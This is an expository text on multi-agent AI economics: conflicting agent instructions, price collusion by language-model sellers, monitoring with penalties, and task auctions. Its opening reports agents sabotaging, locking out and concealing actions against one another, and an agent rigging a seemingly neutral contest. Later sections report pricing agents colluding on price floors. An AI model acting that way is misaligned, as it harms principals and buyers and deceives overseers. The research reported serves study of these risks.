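Some conflicts are real, and no scheduling rule or extra information will remove them. In the Anthropic experiment with incompatible instructions, three copies of a model each had to rewrite the same program in a different programming language. At first, none knew the others existed. With every model tested, the agents soon assumed the others were obstructing them on purpose. They sabotaged one another's work, locked one another out and sometimes disguised what they had done.

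Anthropic ran the experiment 120 times per model, for up to four hours each time. With Claude Mythos 5, 98% of runs ended in a truce, which required all three agents to agree. Most runs with the older Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended with one agent shutting the others out, or didn't settle. Agents that reached a truce often apologised, removed their harmful code and asked a human to decide. But in some of the Mythos runs that ended in a truce, one agent had first won by force and then reversed what it had done. Anthropic concludes that more capable models are not necessarily better at coordinating, and can take forceful action faster.

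The share of truces doesn't measure welfare. If welfare depends only on the three instructions, at most one principal can get what they asked for, whether or not the agents fight. Fighting wastes time and causes damage. A truce avoids some of that, but it may leave all three instructions unfulfilled until a human steps in.

In several Mythos 5 runs, the agents settled the matter with a performance contest between the languages, and the losers stopped following their own instructions. The agent assigned to Rust had looked for a test that would seem neutral but probably favour Rust. This bound the losing agents' principals to the result of a contest that their agents had agreed to and a rival had helped design.

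## Pricing agents and the question of whose welfare counts

When agents share a server or a budget, their choices mostly affect their own principals, so cooperation usually helps everyone whose welfare counts. But when sellers' agents cooperate on prices, buyers pay more, and they have no agent in the game. Anyone evaluating such a market has to decide whether to count the buyers' welfare.

Suppose two sellers offer the same product, which costs them 10 per unit. At price p, buyers want 20 − p units and go to the cheaper seller. At any shared price above 10, a seller gains by charging slightly less and taking the whole market, so competition pushes the price down to 10. If the sellers instead maximise their joint profit, (p − 10)(20 − p), they charge 15. Buyers' surplus is what the units are worth to buyers minus what they pay.

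| | Price | Units sold | Sellers' profit | Buyers' surplus | Total surplus |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Competition | 10 | 10 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Joint profit maximisation | 15 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 37.5 |

If only the sellers count, the price of anarchy under competition is 0, the worst possible score, because sellers earn no profit when they could earn 25. If buyers count too, it is 1, because competition achieves the maximum total welfare of 50. A price of 15 scores 1 if only sellers count and 0.75 if buyers count too.

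Sourbut and colleagues' measures for delegation games count only the principals' welfare. By those measures, two agents that serve their sellers faithfully and cooperate perfectly have no room to improve at a price of 15.

### When undercutting doesn't pay

At a price of 15, each seller earns 12.5 per round. One that undercuts slightly earns almost 25, so in a single round it should do so. If the game repeats and the rival responds by charging 10 forever, the undercutter loses 12.5 in every later round. Let δ be the weight a seller gives to the next round's profit relative to this round's. Keeping the price at 15 is worthwhile if

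12.5 / (1 − δ) ≥ 25,

which means that δ must be at least 1/2. If the rival notices undercutting only with probability ρ, the threshold rises to 1/(1 + ρ), or 0.8 when ρ is 1/4. With n sellers and perfect monitoring it is 1 − 1/n, because each gets a smaller share of the joint profit but could still take the whole market for a round.

*On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (Keppo, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a similar model to predict which differences between agents should break collusion. It should be enough for one seller to be impatient or unable to see its rival's prices.

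### What pricing agents did in experiments

In Anthropic's pricing game, between three and eight agents paid the same wholesale price, and each tried to maximise its own profit. When they had a private channel, they began to collude almost at once, and by round 3 they had explicitly agreed on minimum prices. One agent wrote in round 1 that "a price war just burns everyone's margin". When the researchers removed every direct channel, the agents matched prices to the penny through a public listings board. Matching alone doesn't prove collusion, since competing sellers in the example above would also charge the same price. Anthropic doesn't report how far prices rose above cost, so the experiment doesn't show how much buyers would lose.

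Keppo and colleagues measured the prices set by agents based on a DeepSeek model with 32 billion parameters. Each unit cost $1. A seller that charged slightly more than its rival kept some of its customers, so the competitive price with two sellers was above cost, at $1.47. The price that maximised joint profit was $1.92. The agents didn't know the demand formula. The researchers told "patient" agents to use a δ of 0.95 and "impatient" ones to care only about the current round. The table shows averages over ten runs of up to 1,000 rounds.

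| Sellers | Price | Above $1.47 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two patient agents | $1.80 | 22% |
| Two impatient agents | $1.47 | 0% |
| One patient, one impatient | $1.62 | 10% |
| Two patient agents, only one of which sees its rival's past prices | $1.58 | 7% |
| A patient agent and a simple trial-and-error learner | $1.51 to $1.58 | 2% to 8% |
| Two patient agents, one on a smaller model | $1.78 | 21% |
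| Three patient agents | $2.00 | 36% |
| Four patient agents | $1.63 | 11% |
| Five patient agents | $1.51 | 3% |

Differences in patience and information reduced prices, as the model predicts. A difference in model size didn't, because the larger model held a steady price and the smaller one learned to follow it. The simple learner used Q-learning, an algorithm that estimates the long-run value of each price from experience. It didn't respond to the language model's attempts to keep prices high and stable.

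Keppo and colleagues understate the price increases for larger groups because they compare every price with $1.47. In their demand formula, the competitive price falls as sellers join, to about $1.37 with three, $1.33 with four and $1.31 with five. Measured against those prices, the increases are about 46%, 23% and 15%. Three agents reached exactly the price that maximises their joint profit, and even five kept prices well above the competitive level.

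Collusion was also more robust with a stronger model. Two patient GPT-5-mini agents charged $2.31, more than a monopolist would. Prices were still 36% above the competitive level when one agent was impatient, and 42% above it when prices were hidden from one agent. Both markups exceed the 22% that two identical DeepSeek agents reached.

Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, found that how a seller deploys a model can matter more than any of this. In their main market, each unit costs sellers 0.10, buyers pay up to 0.36, and the cheapest seller gets all the demand. They deployed Gemini 3 Flash in two ways. One agent set a price every round after reading a full record of recent rounds, including its rival's prices. The other saw only a summary of its own results and, every 25 or 50 rounds, assigned probabilities to 21 possible prices.

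Buyers kept 15% of the surplus when the two competing agents had full records and 95% when they had summaries. Total surplus was the same, because buyers in this market purchase the same amount at any price up to 0.36. A ratio based on total surplus would therefore show no loss, even though most of the buyers' gains went to the sellers when the agents had full records. In a market where high prices drive some buyers away, total welfare was 12.9% below its competitive-equilibrium level with full records and 0.8% below it with summaries.

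Bichler and colleagues then changed one feature at a time. Asking for probabilities instead of a price left prices at the monopoly level. Hiding the rival's prices cut the excess over the competitive price roughly in half, and so did summarising the history. When agents had full records and could see the rival's prices, nearly all of their notes discussed the rival, for example the need to avoid a price war, while agents that had neither wrote mostly about which prices had sold.

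Hiding prices is not a reliable fix, however. In one pairing, an agent with a full record faced an agent that saw only summaries and set its prices every round. The average market price was 0.36 when both could see their rival's prices and 0.26 when the second agent couldn't, which was still about twice the highest competitive price. The second agent had learned from its own sales that high prices worked. Adding sellers didn't always help either. Three agents with full records averaged 0.26 near the end of a run, while four held the price at the 0.36 ceiling. Each result comes from a single run, so it shows that the outcome is possible but not how often it occurs.

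### High prices without an agreement or a threat

For more than a century, US law has tried to keep prices fair mainly by banning secret deals between sellers, as Quanta Magazine's *The Game Theory of How Algorithms Can Drive Up Prices* (2025) explains. A ban on communication would cover the price floors that Anthropic's agents negotiated in private, but not the price matching on the listings board. A stricter law could also ban algorithms that punish a rival for cutting its price. Even that wouldn't prevent all unfairly high prices, because they can arise when neither seller threatens the other.

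Suppose a product costs nothing to make, and in each round one buyer will pay up to $100 for it. Two sellers set prices in whole dollars, and the cheaper one makes the sale. Seller B flips a coin each round and charges either $45 or $100, whatever its rival does. Seller A uses a no-regret learning algorithm. If A charges $44, it always sells and earns $44 per round. If it charges $99, it sells only when B charges $100, but earns $49.50 per round on average. No other price earns more, so A learns to charge $99.

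The buyer now pays $45 half the time and $99 the other half, an average of $72, whereas competition would bring the price down to a dollar or two. B earns $22.50 per round, far more than it would under competition. B's prices don't depend on what A does, so it can't be punishing A, and A is only choosing what has worked best.

Arunachaleswaran, Collina and colleagues (2024) prove in *Algorithmic Collusion Without Threats* that this is a general problem. If one seller commits to any no-regret algorithm and the other earns at least as much as it would with random prices, both earn a fixed share of the monopoly revenue, however finely sellers can adjust their prices. The proven share is small, but numerical evidence suggests that a well-chosen price distribution can bring the average price to about 74% of the monopoly price. Some such pairs of algorithms are even a Nash equilibrium, meaning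 that neither seller would gain by switching to another algorithm.

Earlier sections used low regret to guarantee reasonable efficiency. In the coin-flip example, low regret guarantees the buyer nothing, because regret measures only how well a seller has served its own interests.

Many pairs of learners do reach competitive prices. Bichler and colleagues ran seven standard algorithms against one another and against copies of themselves. One of the seven, UCB, favours options that have done well or that it has rarely tried. Of the 21 pairings without UCB, 20 ended at competitive prices after ten million rounds. When two UCB learners were paired, their prices stayed 93% of the way from cost to the price ceiling. Reaching competitive prices could also take a long time, typically about 600,000 rounds for pairs in which neither algorithm used the rival's prices.

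One proposed test is to audit each seller's swap regret, the stricter measure that checks each of its prices separately. Arunachaleswaran and colleagues cite proofs that average prices become competitive if both sellers' swap regret shrinks to zero. In the coin-flip example, A would pass and B would fail, because B could have earned $98 per round by always charging $98 against the prices A actually charged. In practice, A would soon have lowered its prices too. But competition depends on sellers that undercut even so, and the audit would in effect require B to do that. *Breaking Algorithmic Collusion in Human-AI Ecosystems* (2025) finds that any collusion that relies on sustained high prices is fragile to such defections.

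### Monitoring with penalties

Another approach is to make collusion unprofitable. Pierucci, Galisai and colleagues (2026) argue in *Institutional AI* that agents that each pass an alignment check can still drift into collusion, so designers should also change the agents' incentives. They propose a "governance graph", a public set of rules that lists the states an agent can be in, such as warned or suspended, and what moves it from one to another.

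A penalty deters collusion if pS ≥ Δπ, where p is the probability of detection, S is the cost of the penalty and Δπ is the extra profit from colluding. In the two-seller example, collusion earns each seller an extra 12.5 per round. If a monitor detects the collusion a quarter of the time, the penalty has to be at least 50.

*Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026), a companion paper with the same main title, tested the idea in a market where two firms each decide how much of two goods to produce. Each firm can make one of the goods more cheaply. An automatic monitor looked for signs that the firms were dividing the market and responded with warnings, then fines of 35% to 100% of a round's profit, then suspension. Firms could earn back good standing. The table compares this system with no rules and with a written ban in the agents' prompts, with 90 runs of each.

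| | No rules | Written ban | Monitoring with penalties |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Average collusion score, from 0 to 4 | 3.1 | 3.0 | 1.8 |
| Runs with severe collusion | 50% | 44% | 6% |

The score fell for all six combinations of models. The threat of penalties alone was rarely enough, since the monitor had to act in 81 of the 90 runs and imposed 427 fines.

It is less clear that buyers would benefit. The score measures how far each firm specialises and how concentrated production is, compared with the Nash equilibrium. The monitor penalises the same two things, so some improvement in the score is almost guaranteed. Specialisation can also be efficient when firms have different costs.

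In the earlier study that this test replicates, one firm often made about 80 units of a good and the other about 5. Costs were 40 and 50 per unit, and the price was 100 minus half the total quantity. That split gives a price of 57.5, compared with 63.3 at the Nash equilibrium. Buyers would pay less than under ordinary competition between the two firms, yet the split would be scored as severe collusion. The test is good evidence that penalties change what agents do, but a regulator would also want to know what happened to prices.

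Telling agents not to collude worked in one test and failed in another. When Keppo and colleagues told two patient GPT-5-mini agents to avoid collusion, the price fell from $2.31 to $1.04, just above cost. In the test by Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues, the same model's collusion score rose from 2.9 to 3.6 under the written ban. The two tests used different instructions and markets, and an agent may not recognise specialisation in its cheaper good as collusion. Even where a prompt works, a seller has little reason to include it, and a regulator would struggle to check that the seller had done so.

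### Measures borrowed from human markets

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (Idowu, Almasoud and Alfahid, 2026) reviews the measures regulators use against human cartels and considers which would carry over to AI agents. The measures include penalties, monitoring, rewards for confession, changes to market rules, and independent oversight.

Some of these ideas have support from theory or simulation. Idowu and colleagues describe an experiment by Chica and colleagues in which Q-learning agents were penalised for pricing above the market average. Collusion fell towards zero as the penalty grew. Idowu and colleagues also describe a proposal by Banerjee to protect the first seller that undercuts a collusive price. If rivals retaliate by cutting their own prices, the platform tops up that seller's revenue. In the two-seller example, a seller that undercut the price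 of 15 would no longer have to fear the years at 10. Both sellers would then rush to undercut, and the platform might never have to pay.

Agents could exploit such a scheme by taking turns to collude and defect. Rewards for confession also might not work on an agent that has learned to charge high prices by trial and error, because it may have nothing to confess. Bans on particular agents are easy to evade, since a developer can change a model slightly and release it under a new name. Penalising the business that uses the agent would be more effective, because a business can't replace itself as easily.

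Market rules could limit what sellers see. The US Department of Justice's settlement with RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted the use of competitors' private data. The experiments by Keppo and colleagues give that approach some support. Bichler and colleagues suggest that platforms could give agents delayed or summarised market data instead of rivals' full price histories. Public prices are harder to restrict, since buyers need them to compare offers. Bichler and colleagues also recommend testing the whole deployed system against different opponents, because a model that prices competitively in one set-up may not in another.

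All these measures must distinguish harmful coordination from useful coordination. In the compute-budget experiments by Paliskara and colleagues, agents that agreed to hold back low-value jobs would have left more for everyone. Sellers' agents that agree to hold back supply do much the same thing, but at the buyers' expense. A monitor that looked only for agreements or similar behaviour would treat the two cases alike. It could also flag copies of one model that act alike without coordinating. Idowu and colleagues warn that heavy penalties could make agents avoid legitimate cooperation.

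They recommend comparing behaviour with a competitive baseline for each type of market, but note that in new uses of AI nobody may know what competition would look like. The baseline is easiest to find where costs are known. In the two-seller example, a platform that knows the product costs 10 can see that a price of 15 is too high, whether the agents reached it by agreement, threats or learning.

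## Auctions that assign tasks to AI agents

A platform can recognise an inflated price only if it knows what the work costs. A platform that passes users' prompts to outside agents often doesn't know this, because each operator keeps its costs and abilities private. The platform could test every model on every kind of task, but this gets harder as the number of models grows. It could instead let the agents bid for each prompt.

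### Bidding for a prompt

*Price of Anarchy of First-Price Auctions in Agentic Markets*, by Trivedi, Eisenstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind, analyses a market of this kind. The agent that wins a prompt answers it, pays to run its model and collects a reward that depends on the answer's quality. For example, a user might deposit the reward in advance, and the platform might release it if the agent's code passes a set of tests. An agent's value for a prompt is its expected reward minus its expected cost. If an agent has an 80% chance of earning 10 cents and expects to spend 3 cents, its value for the prompt is 5 cents.

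If this agent wins the prompt and pays the platform 4 cents, it keeps 1 cent on average. Welfare is the combined gain of the agents and the platform. The payment only moves money between them, so welfare equals the winner's value, here 5 cents. Users add nothing to welfare because the model assumes they pay exactly what the answer is worth to them. Welfare is highest when each prompt goes to the agent with the highest value for it.

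### Truthful auctions

In a second-price auction, the highest bidder wins but pays the second-highest bid. Suppose a prompt is worth 5 cents to an agent. If the best rival bid is 4 cents, the agent pays 4 cents with any winning bid, so bidding below 5 can't save it money and might lose it the prompt. If the best rival bid is 6 cents, the agent could win only by paying 6 cents for something worth 5. Bidding its true value is therefore optimal whatever the others do, which makes the auction a truthful mechanism.

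The Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction extends the idea to several tasks at once. It picks the assignment with the highest total reported value and charges each agent the amount by which its presence reduces the others' total reported value. Suppose three agents can each take one task and have the following values, in cents.

| | Task 1 | Task 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent A | 10 | 6 |
| Agent B | 8 | 7 |
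| Agent C | 5 | 5 |

The best assignment gives task 1 to A and task 2 to B, for a total of 17. Without A, B would take task 1 and C task 2, which would be worth a total of 13 to them. With A present, B and C get a total of only 7, so A pays the difference, 6. By the same reasoning, B pays 5.

Some truthful mechanisms are designed to minimise the user's expected payment rather than maximise welfare. *Truthful and Expected-Payment-Optimal Model Routing in Graph-Based Agentic Workflows* (2026) presents one that assigns linked tasks to model providers. Providers report their costs, and the mechanism ranks them by "virtual cost", c + G(c)/g(c), where c is the reported cost and G and g are the cumulative distribution and density of that provider's possible costs. Suppose one provider's cost for a single task is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 10 cents, and another's anything from 6 to 10.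 Their virtual costs are 2c and 2c − 6. If the first reports 5 cents and the second 7, the virtual costs are 10 and 8, so the second gets the task even though its cost is 2 cents higher.

Even a second-price auction has bad equilibria. Suppose a prompt is worth 10 cents to bidder A and 1 cent to bidder B, but A bids 0 and B bids 11. B wins and pays nothing, and A could win only by paying 11, so neither gains by changing its bid. Welfare is a tenth of the optimum, and other values can make that fraction arbitrarily small. Theorists usually rule out such cases by assuming that nobody bids above its value, since overbidding never does better than a truthful bid and can lose money.

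In practice, the winner of a second-price auction can't easily check that the second bid was real, so a dishonest platform could invent one to raise the price. Second-price auctions also make collusion easier to sustain. If the bidder with the highest value bids truthfully and the others agree to bid low, a member that breaks the agreement can win only by outbidding that bidder, and would then pay more than the prompt is worth to it.

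Bidders may also fail to see that bidding truthfully is their best strategy. People have often departed from truthful bidding in sealed second-price auctions, and they do better when the price rises on a clock and they only have to decide when to drop out. *Engineering Simplicity* (2026) compares the two formats with language models as bidders and argues that simple interfaces also steer them toward truthful bidding.

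### How a first-price auction picks the wrong agent

In a first-price auction, the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. The rule is easy to check, but an agent that bids its full value earns nothing even when it wins. Agents therefore bid below their values, which economists call shading. The agent with the highest value still wins if everyone shades by the same proportion, but unequal shading can let an agent with a lower value win, which makes the assignment less efficient.

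Suppose agent A's value for a prompt is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 20 cents, and agent B's anything from 0 to 12. Each knows its own value but only the range of the other's. With values a and b and all bids measured in units of 15 cents, the equilibrium bids are

A: (√(1 + a²) − 1) / a  B: (1 − √(1 − b²)) / b.

If a prompt is worth 11 cents to agent A and 10 cents to agent B, A may still lose the auction. A expects a weaker rival than B does, so it bids further below its value. A bids 4.9 cents and B bids 5.7, so B wins and total welfare is one cent lower than if A had won.

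The auction assigns 7.5% of prompts to the wrong agent. The two agents' values are usually close in those cases, so the auction still achieves 98.6% of the highest possible welfare. If both agents had the same range of values, they would shade their bids equally and no welfare would be lost.

### What the worst equilibrium can cost

A first-price auction achieves at least half the optimum at every Bayes-Nash equilibrium, and the proof is short. In this kind of equilibrium, each agent knows its own value and the probability distribution of the others' values. In the proof, v is the highest value for a given prompt and R is the winning bid.

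1. Any agent could bid half its value instead of its usual bid.
2. Take the agent with the highest value. If R is below v/2, bidding half would win the prompt and leave a profit of v/2. Otherwise R is already at least v/2. In both cases, the profit from bidding half plus R is at least v/2.
3. At equilibrium, no agent gains on average by changing its bid, and bidding half its value never loses an agent money. The agents' actual profits plus R therefore average at least half the average of v.
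4. Profits plus R are the total welfare.

Like the smoothness proofs for congestion games, this argument compares each agent's equilibrium bid with one simple alternative. That alternative depends only on the agent's own value, so the agent doesn't need to know whether its value is the highest.

A better alternative gives a better guarantee. Let the agent choose a random bid t between 0 and (1 − 1/e)v, with probability density 1/(v − t), where e is about 2.718. If the highest rival bid is p, and p lies in this range, the average profit is

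∫ (v − t) · 1/(v − t) dt = (1 − 1/e)v − p,

with the integral running from p to (1 − 1/e)v. If p is higher, the agent loses the prompt and earns nothing, but p alone already exceeds (1 − 1/e)v. The rest of the proof is unchanged, so welfare is at least 1 − 1/e, or 63.2%, of the optimum, however the agents' values are correlated. Jin and Lu proved that the guarantee rises to 1 − 1/e², or 86.5%, if the values are independent. They also showed that even the best equilibrium can lose this much, so recommending a good equilibrium wouldn't always solve the problem.

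### Competitive floors

Trivedi and colleagues argue that first-price auctions, which can lose up to 37% in general, usually have a much milder worst case in markets for AI agents because several models are nearly as good as the best one. They attribute this partly to developers training cheaper models to imitate expensive ones.

They define a competitive floor with three numbers. A market has an (f, m, ε) floor if, with probability at least 1 − ε, at least m agents value the prompt at f times the expected top value or more. In the simplest case, two agents always do. Suppose the expected top value is 10 cents and f is 0.5. If the winning bid were ever below 5 cents, at least one agent with a value of 5 or more would gain by bidding higher, so competition pushes the winning bid up to at least 5. Applying the previous argument to the value above 5 then secures 63.2% of the remaining 5 cents.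 Total welfare is at least 5 + 3.16 = 8.16 cents, or about 82% of the optimum. In general, the guarantee is

(1 − 1/e) + f/e,

which approaches 100% as f approaches 1.

Sometimes only one model can handle an unusual prompt. Agents that know this can happen, but can't see when, have a reason to shade more. The full theorem therefore subtracts a penalty:

welfare / optimum ≥ (1 − 1/e) + f · max(0, 1/e − S),

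where S = [εᵐ⁻¹ · (m − (m − 1)ε)]^(1/m).

Suppose f is 0.9 and the floor fails on 10% of prompts. With two agents above the floor, the penalty cancels the improvement and the guarantee stays at 63%. The guarantee rises to 74% with four such agents and 84% with 16. A few extra credible competitors therefore strengthen a platform's guarantee more than one might expect, even if they rarely win.

The floor is most likely to fail on prompts that need a rare skill. In an example by Trivedi and colleagues, a market has 100 models, and each model has an 80% chance of having any given skill. A prompt that needs nine skills still has about 13 capable models on average. If at most 3% of prompts need more than nine skills, and every capable model has the same value, the guarantee is 89%.

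A platform can also create a floor by entering its own model in the auction. It announces what the prompt is worth to that model and bids exactly that amount, which acts as a reserve price, the lowest bid that can win. If this value is on average a share f of the top value, the guarantee is again (1 − 1/e) + f/e. A rival had to reach the floor on every prompt for this guarantee to hold, but the platform's model only has to reach it on average. The platform must bid honestly, however, and other agents may doubt that it will.

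The guarantee also improves when models' values are closer to independent. These values tend to rise and fall together because some prompts are easy and others hard. But everyone can see the prompt, and the variation that remains after accounting for it may be nearly independent across models. Trivedi and colleagues prove that the guarantee approaches 86.5% as the remaining dependence shrinks. In their data, the prompt explained 67% of the variation in a model's value on average, and adding a rival's value explained only 5 percentage points more. This is encouraging but doesn't establish a particular guarantee, because they didn't measure the kind of dependence that the theorem uses. They had also estimated each value from similar prompts, which makes the prompt look more informative than it is.

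### A simulated market with 110 models

Trivedi and colleagues tested the theory on a dataset with more than 30,000 prompts and the scores of 110 models. Each model's value was its estimated chance of a correct answer minus a cost that rose with the model's size. They sorted the prompts into 20 clusters and computed approximate equilibria for each. Bidders knew the cluster and their own value, but only the distribution of their rivals' values.

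| How prompts reach models | Welfare, as a share of the optimum | In the worst cluster |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First-price auction, typical equilibrium | 99.2% | 96.0% |
| First-price auction, adversarial equilibrium | 98.8% | 93.0% |
| Best model for each cluster | 89.4% | 64.0% |
| Best single model for everything | 78.1% | 6.0% |
| At random | 54.2% | 8.3% |

In the adversarial equilibrium, each bidder chose the bid that was worst for welfare while keeping at least 95% of its best possible profit. The competitive-floor theorem guaranteed 79.9% in this market. The auction beat the fixed rules because a specialist could outbid the usual leader on prompts where the leader was weak.

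Smaller markets show why competition matters. The next table compares groups of four models with almost the same optimal welfare, at adversarial equilibria.

| Group | Gap between best and second-best value | Average shading by the winner | Welfare lost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Four similar general models | 7.7% | 12.3% | 0.4% |
| Four general models with different strengths | 17.1% | 19.8% | 1.2% |
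| One strong model, three weak or specialised | 35.6% | 29.1% | 5.1% |
| Two strong models, two weak | 15.9% | 22.3% | 0.8% |

A single strong model can shade its bids heavily because it often has no close rival. Replacing a weak model with a second strong one removes most of the loss.

Screening out weak models before the auction did little to raise average welfare. With five models drawn at random, it stayed at about 99% when the platform excluded models whose average value for a cluster was below 60% of the leader's. Stricter screening lowered welfare because it removed models that would have been best for particular prompts. When only the leader could bid, welfare fell to about 91%.

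A program, not a language model, computed the bids in this simulation. It searched downwards from truthful bids, so it may have missed worse equilibria. Shah, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from Synthetic Labs*, found that reasoning language models bid much like risk-averse people. In a first-price auction, risk-averse bidders shade their bids less, because they will give up some profit to win more often. This wouldn't reduce welfare if all the agents did it to the same extent, but agents running on different models might shade by different amounts.

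The models being auctioned were also old and mostly small, such as Mistral 7B and Yi-34B, so the gap between the best model and the rest could be different today. The theory assumes that rewards measure quality accurately and that the choice of agent affects nobody outside the market. An agent that earned a commission for recommending a product might outbid better agents, and the user would get a worse result.

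### Agents that misjudge their own abilities

Every auction in this section relies on agents making roughly accurate estimates of what a task is worth to them. In *MarketBench*, Fradkin and Krishnan (2026) asked six models to predict their chance of solving each of 93 programming tasks and the number of tokens they would need. The models solved between 75% and 81% of the tasks, but their average predicted success rates ranged from 61% to 93%. Gemini 3 Pro Preview predicted it would use about 1,800 tokens per task but used about 56,000.

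Fradkin and Krishnan then simulated an auction in which a buyer pays only for success and a failure costs the agent $2. The lowest payment at which an agent breaks even is

(token cost + 2 · (1 − p)) / p,

where p is its chance of success. Gemini 3 Pro Preview and GPT-5.2 each solved 80.6% of the tasks, so apart from token costs each should have asked for about $0.48. At its average prediction of 92.9%, Gemini would ask for $0.15. GPT-5.2, which predicted 63.2%, would ask for $1.16, more than the buyer would ever pay. In the simulation, Gemini won 84.6% of its auctions and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%.

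A truthful auction wouldn't fix this, because it only gives agents a reason to report what they believe. Telling the models about their past results made their predictions more accurate, but barely reduced the gap between their profits and those of a bidder that knew in advance which tasks it would solve. These models are about a year old, and newer ones may judge themselves more accurately. *Error-Aware Reverse Auction Mechanism for Large Language Model Routing* (2026) proposes an auction that allows for errors in self-assessment and proves a limit on how much they can reduce welfare.

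The auction design in *Markets, Not Planners* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) requires less of the agents. As *Decentralized LLM Workflows via Sequential Auctions* (Gemp, Trivedi and colleagues, 2026) describes it, agents compete for tasks by reporting their costs and can subcontract parts of the work through further auctions. Payments follow the VCG approach, and a single central model estimates what the work is worth, so the agents only have to estimate their own costs. The token predictions in *MarketBench* suggest that even estimating their own costs may be difficult for agents. A central estimate also brings back some of the burden that auctions were meant to remove, since one model has to be able to assess every kind of task.

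### Auctions for tasks with several steps

Gemp and colleagues instead let each agent learn what its work is worth. Each agent buys a partly finished task, does one step and sells the result to the next agent. The last agent collects the user's reward, and each sale passes part of it back to those who worked earlier. Language models do the work, while small neural networks learn how much to bid.

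A chain of agents that buy and resell unfinished work needs competition at every step. In a simulated translation market, the finished job paid $1, and the cheapest route from French to English went through Spanish. When only one agent could do the next step, it could buy the unfinished work for almost nothing. The agent before it then couldn't cover its costs and left, which removed a buyer for the step before that, and so on until the market collapsed. When each step had four agents whose costs differed only slightly, the market kept going under all the bidding methods.

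In a second-price auction, the buyer pays only the second-highest bid, so if the seller needs the full value of its work to keep going, the platform has to make up the difference. At one step with a single buyer, this would have cost the platform $0.88 on a job worth $1. Without that subsidy, the seller would have received nothing. Gemp and colleagues therefore prefer first-price auctions, although these also collapsed when there was only one buyer.

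In a market for research questions, agents on a small Gemini model answered 73.4% of questions successfully for 0.10 cents each. A single controller on the same model answered 48.4% for 0.03 cents each, and one on a much larger model answered 78.8% for 1.06 cents each. The auction alone does not explain this result, because the market's bidders had learned from experience while the controllers worked only from prompts, and a central model helped the market by scoring each agent's relevance. With a different learning method for the bids, the same market answered only 40.0%.

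### When agents know too much about each other

The bidders in the 110-model market knew the distribution of their rivals' values but not the values themselves. In theory, revealing those values would help each prompt go to the agent that values it most. If a prompt is worth 10 cents to one agent and 8 cents to the next, the first can win it by bidding slightly more than 8 cents.

Experiments on a different kind of auction suggest caution. *Who Should Know What?* (Erdogan, Suzgun and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models in double auctions, where both buyers and sellers name prices. Three buyers each wanted one unit of a good, three sellers each had one to sell, and all six agents ran on the same model. The agents each named one price simultaneously. The rules paired the highest bid with the lowest asking price, the second-highest with the second-lowest, and so on. A pair traded at the midpoint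 of their prices if the bid was at least as high as the asking price, and trading stopped at the first pair whose bid was too low.

Each agent knew its own value or cost. In one version it also knew the ranking of buyers by value and sellers by cost, and in another it knew everyone's exact values and costs. Welfare is the combined gain of buyers and sellers, as a share of the maximum over 30 markets.

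| Model | Rankings only | Exact values and costs |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 94.6% | 64.1% |
| Grok 4.7 | 97.4% | 62.1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 97% | 78% |
| GPT-5.1 | 98.9% | 91.0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 93.6% | 92.0% |

The auctions almost always paired the right buyers with the right sellers. For Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7, trades between those pairs would have produced more than 99% of the possible gains. The trades failed because buyers offered less than sellers asked. With exact information, sellers on all ten models set higher markups over their costs, and buyers on nine of the ten offered less relative to their values.

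A single buyer and seller show how this happens. Suppose a unit costs the seller 40 and is worth 100 to the buyer. The seller knows the buyer could pay 100, so it asks for 80. The buyer knows the seller could accept 40, so it offers 60. They don't trade, and a gain of 60 is lost. This isn't an equilibrium, since the buyer would have gained 20 by offering 80. But if the buyer offers 40 and the seller asks for 100, they still don't trade, and this is an equilibrium because neither can gain by switching alone. They would also be at an equilibrium if both named the same price between 40 and 100, and then they would trade. The price of anarchy is therefore 0, the worst possible, and the price of stability is 1. A suggested price might avoid much of the loss, although Erdogan and colleagues didn't test one.

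When Erdogan and colleagues paired four different models in all six combinations, exact information still lowered average welfare by 4.9 to 14.6 percentage points. The loss tended to be largest where there was most to gain from trade, perhaps because agents had more room to push for a better price.

In another experiment, two agents negotiated to exchange goods, and more information helped when good trades were hard to find. With two kinds of goods, revealing exact values lowered GPT-6 Sol's combined gains from 97.7% to 90.8% of the maximum but raised Claude Sonnet 5's from 72.1% to 85.6%. With ten kinds, doing so improved the results of nine of the ten models and hardly changed GPT-6 Sol's. A platform could therefore start by revealing only enough for agents to find good trades, then test whether more detail helps the particular models using the platform.

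### Auctions for fair allocation

An auction that maximises welfare measured in money favours principals with more money. Suppose a trading firm's agent bids $50 for a computing slot that would save the firm a few minutes, and a student's agent bids $2 for the same slot. The student needs it to finish her thesis but can't afford to bid more. Giving the slot to the firm is optimal by this measure.

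*Virtual Agent Economies* (Tomašev, Franklin et al., 2025) proposes auctions based on the work of philosopher Ronald Dworkin. Every user's agent would receive the same amount of a virtual currency to spend on shared resources, such as computing power, datasets and priority slots. One agent could still outbid another for a slot, but it would then have less to spend on other resources. The aim is to pass Dworkin's "envy test", under which no user would prefer another user's resources and unspent currency to their own.

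Tomašev and colleagues point out that even with equal budgets, a more capable agent may bid more skilfully and get more out of whatever it wins. The auction also leaves out people who have no agent or don't want one to act for them, so their interests would need separate protection. Finally, the allocation that passes the envy test for fairness may have a lower total value than another allocation.

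## Tolls, contracts and mediators

An auction suits a task that only one agent can win. When many agents can use a resource at once, its operator can instead charge each of them for the delay it causes the others.

### Tolls

In the two-endpoint example, all thousand agents choose the fast endpoint, although total delay is lowest when only 500 do. A toll worth half a second on the fast endpoint produces the even split. Each of the 500 agents there then faces 0.5 seconds of delay plus the toll, which together equal the 1-second delay on the slow endpoint, so no agent gains by switching.

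The general formula comes from differentiating total delay. If x agents use a resource with delay c(x), their total delay is x·c(x), and one more agent raises it by about

c(x) + x·c′(x).

The newcomer bears only the first part, so the toll should be x*·c′(x*), where x* is the load under the best plan. On the fast endpoint, c(x) is x/1000 and x* is 500, so the toll is 0.5.

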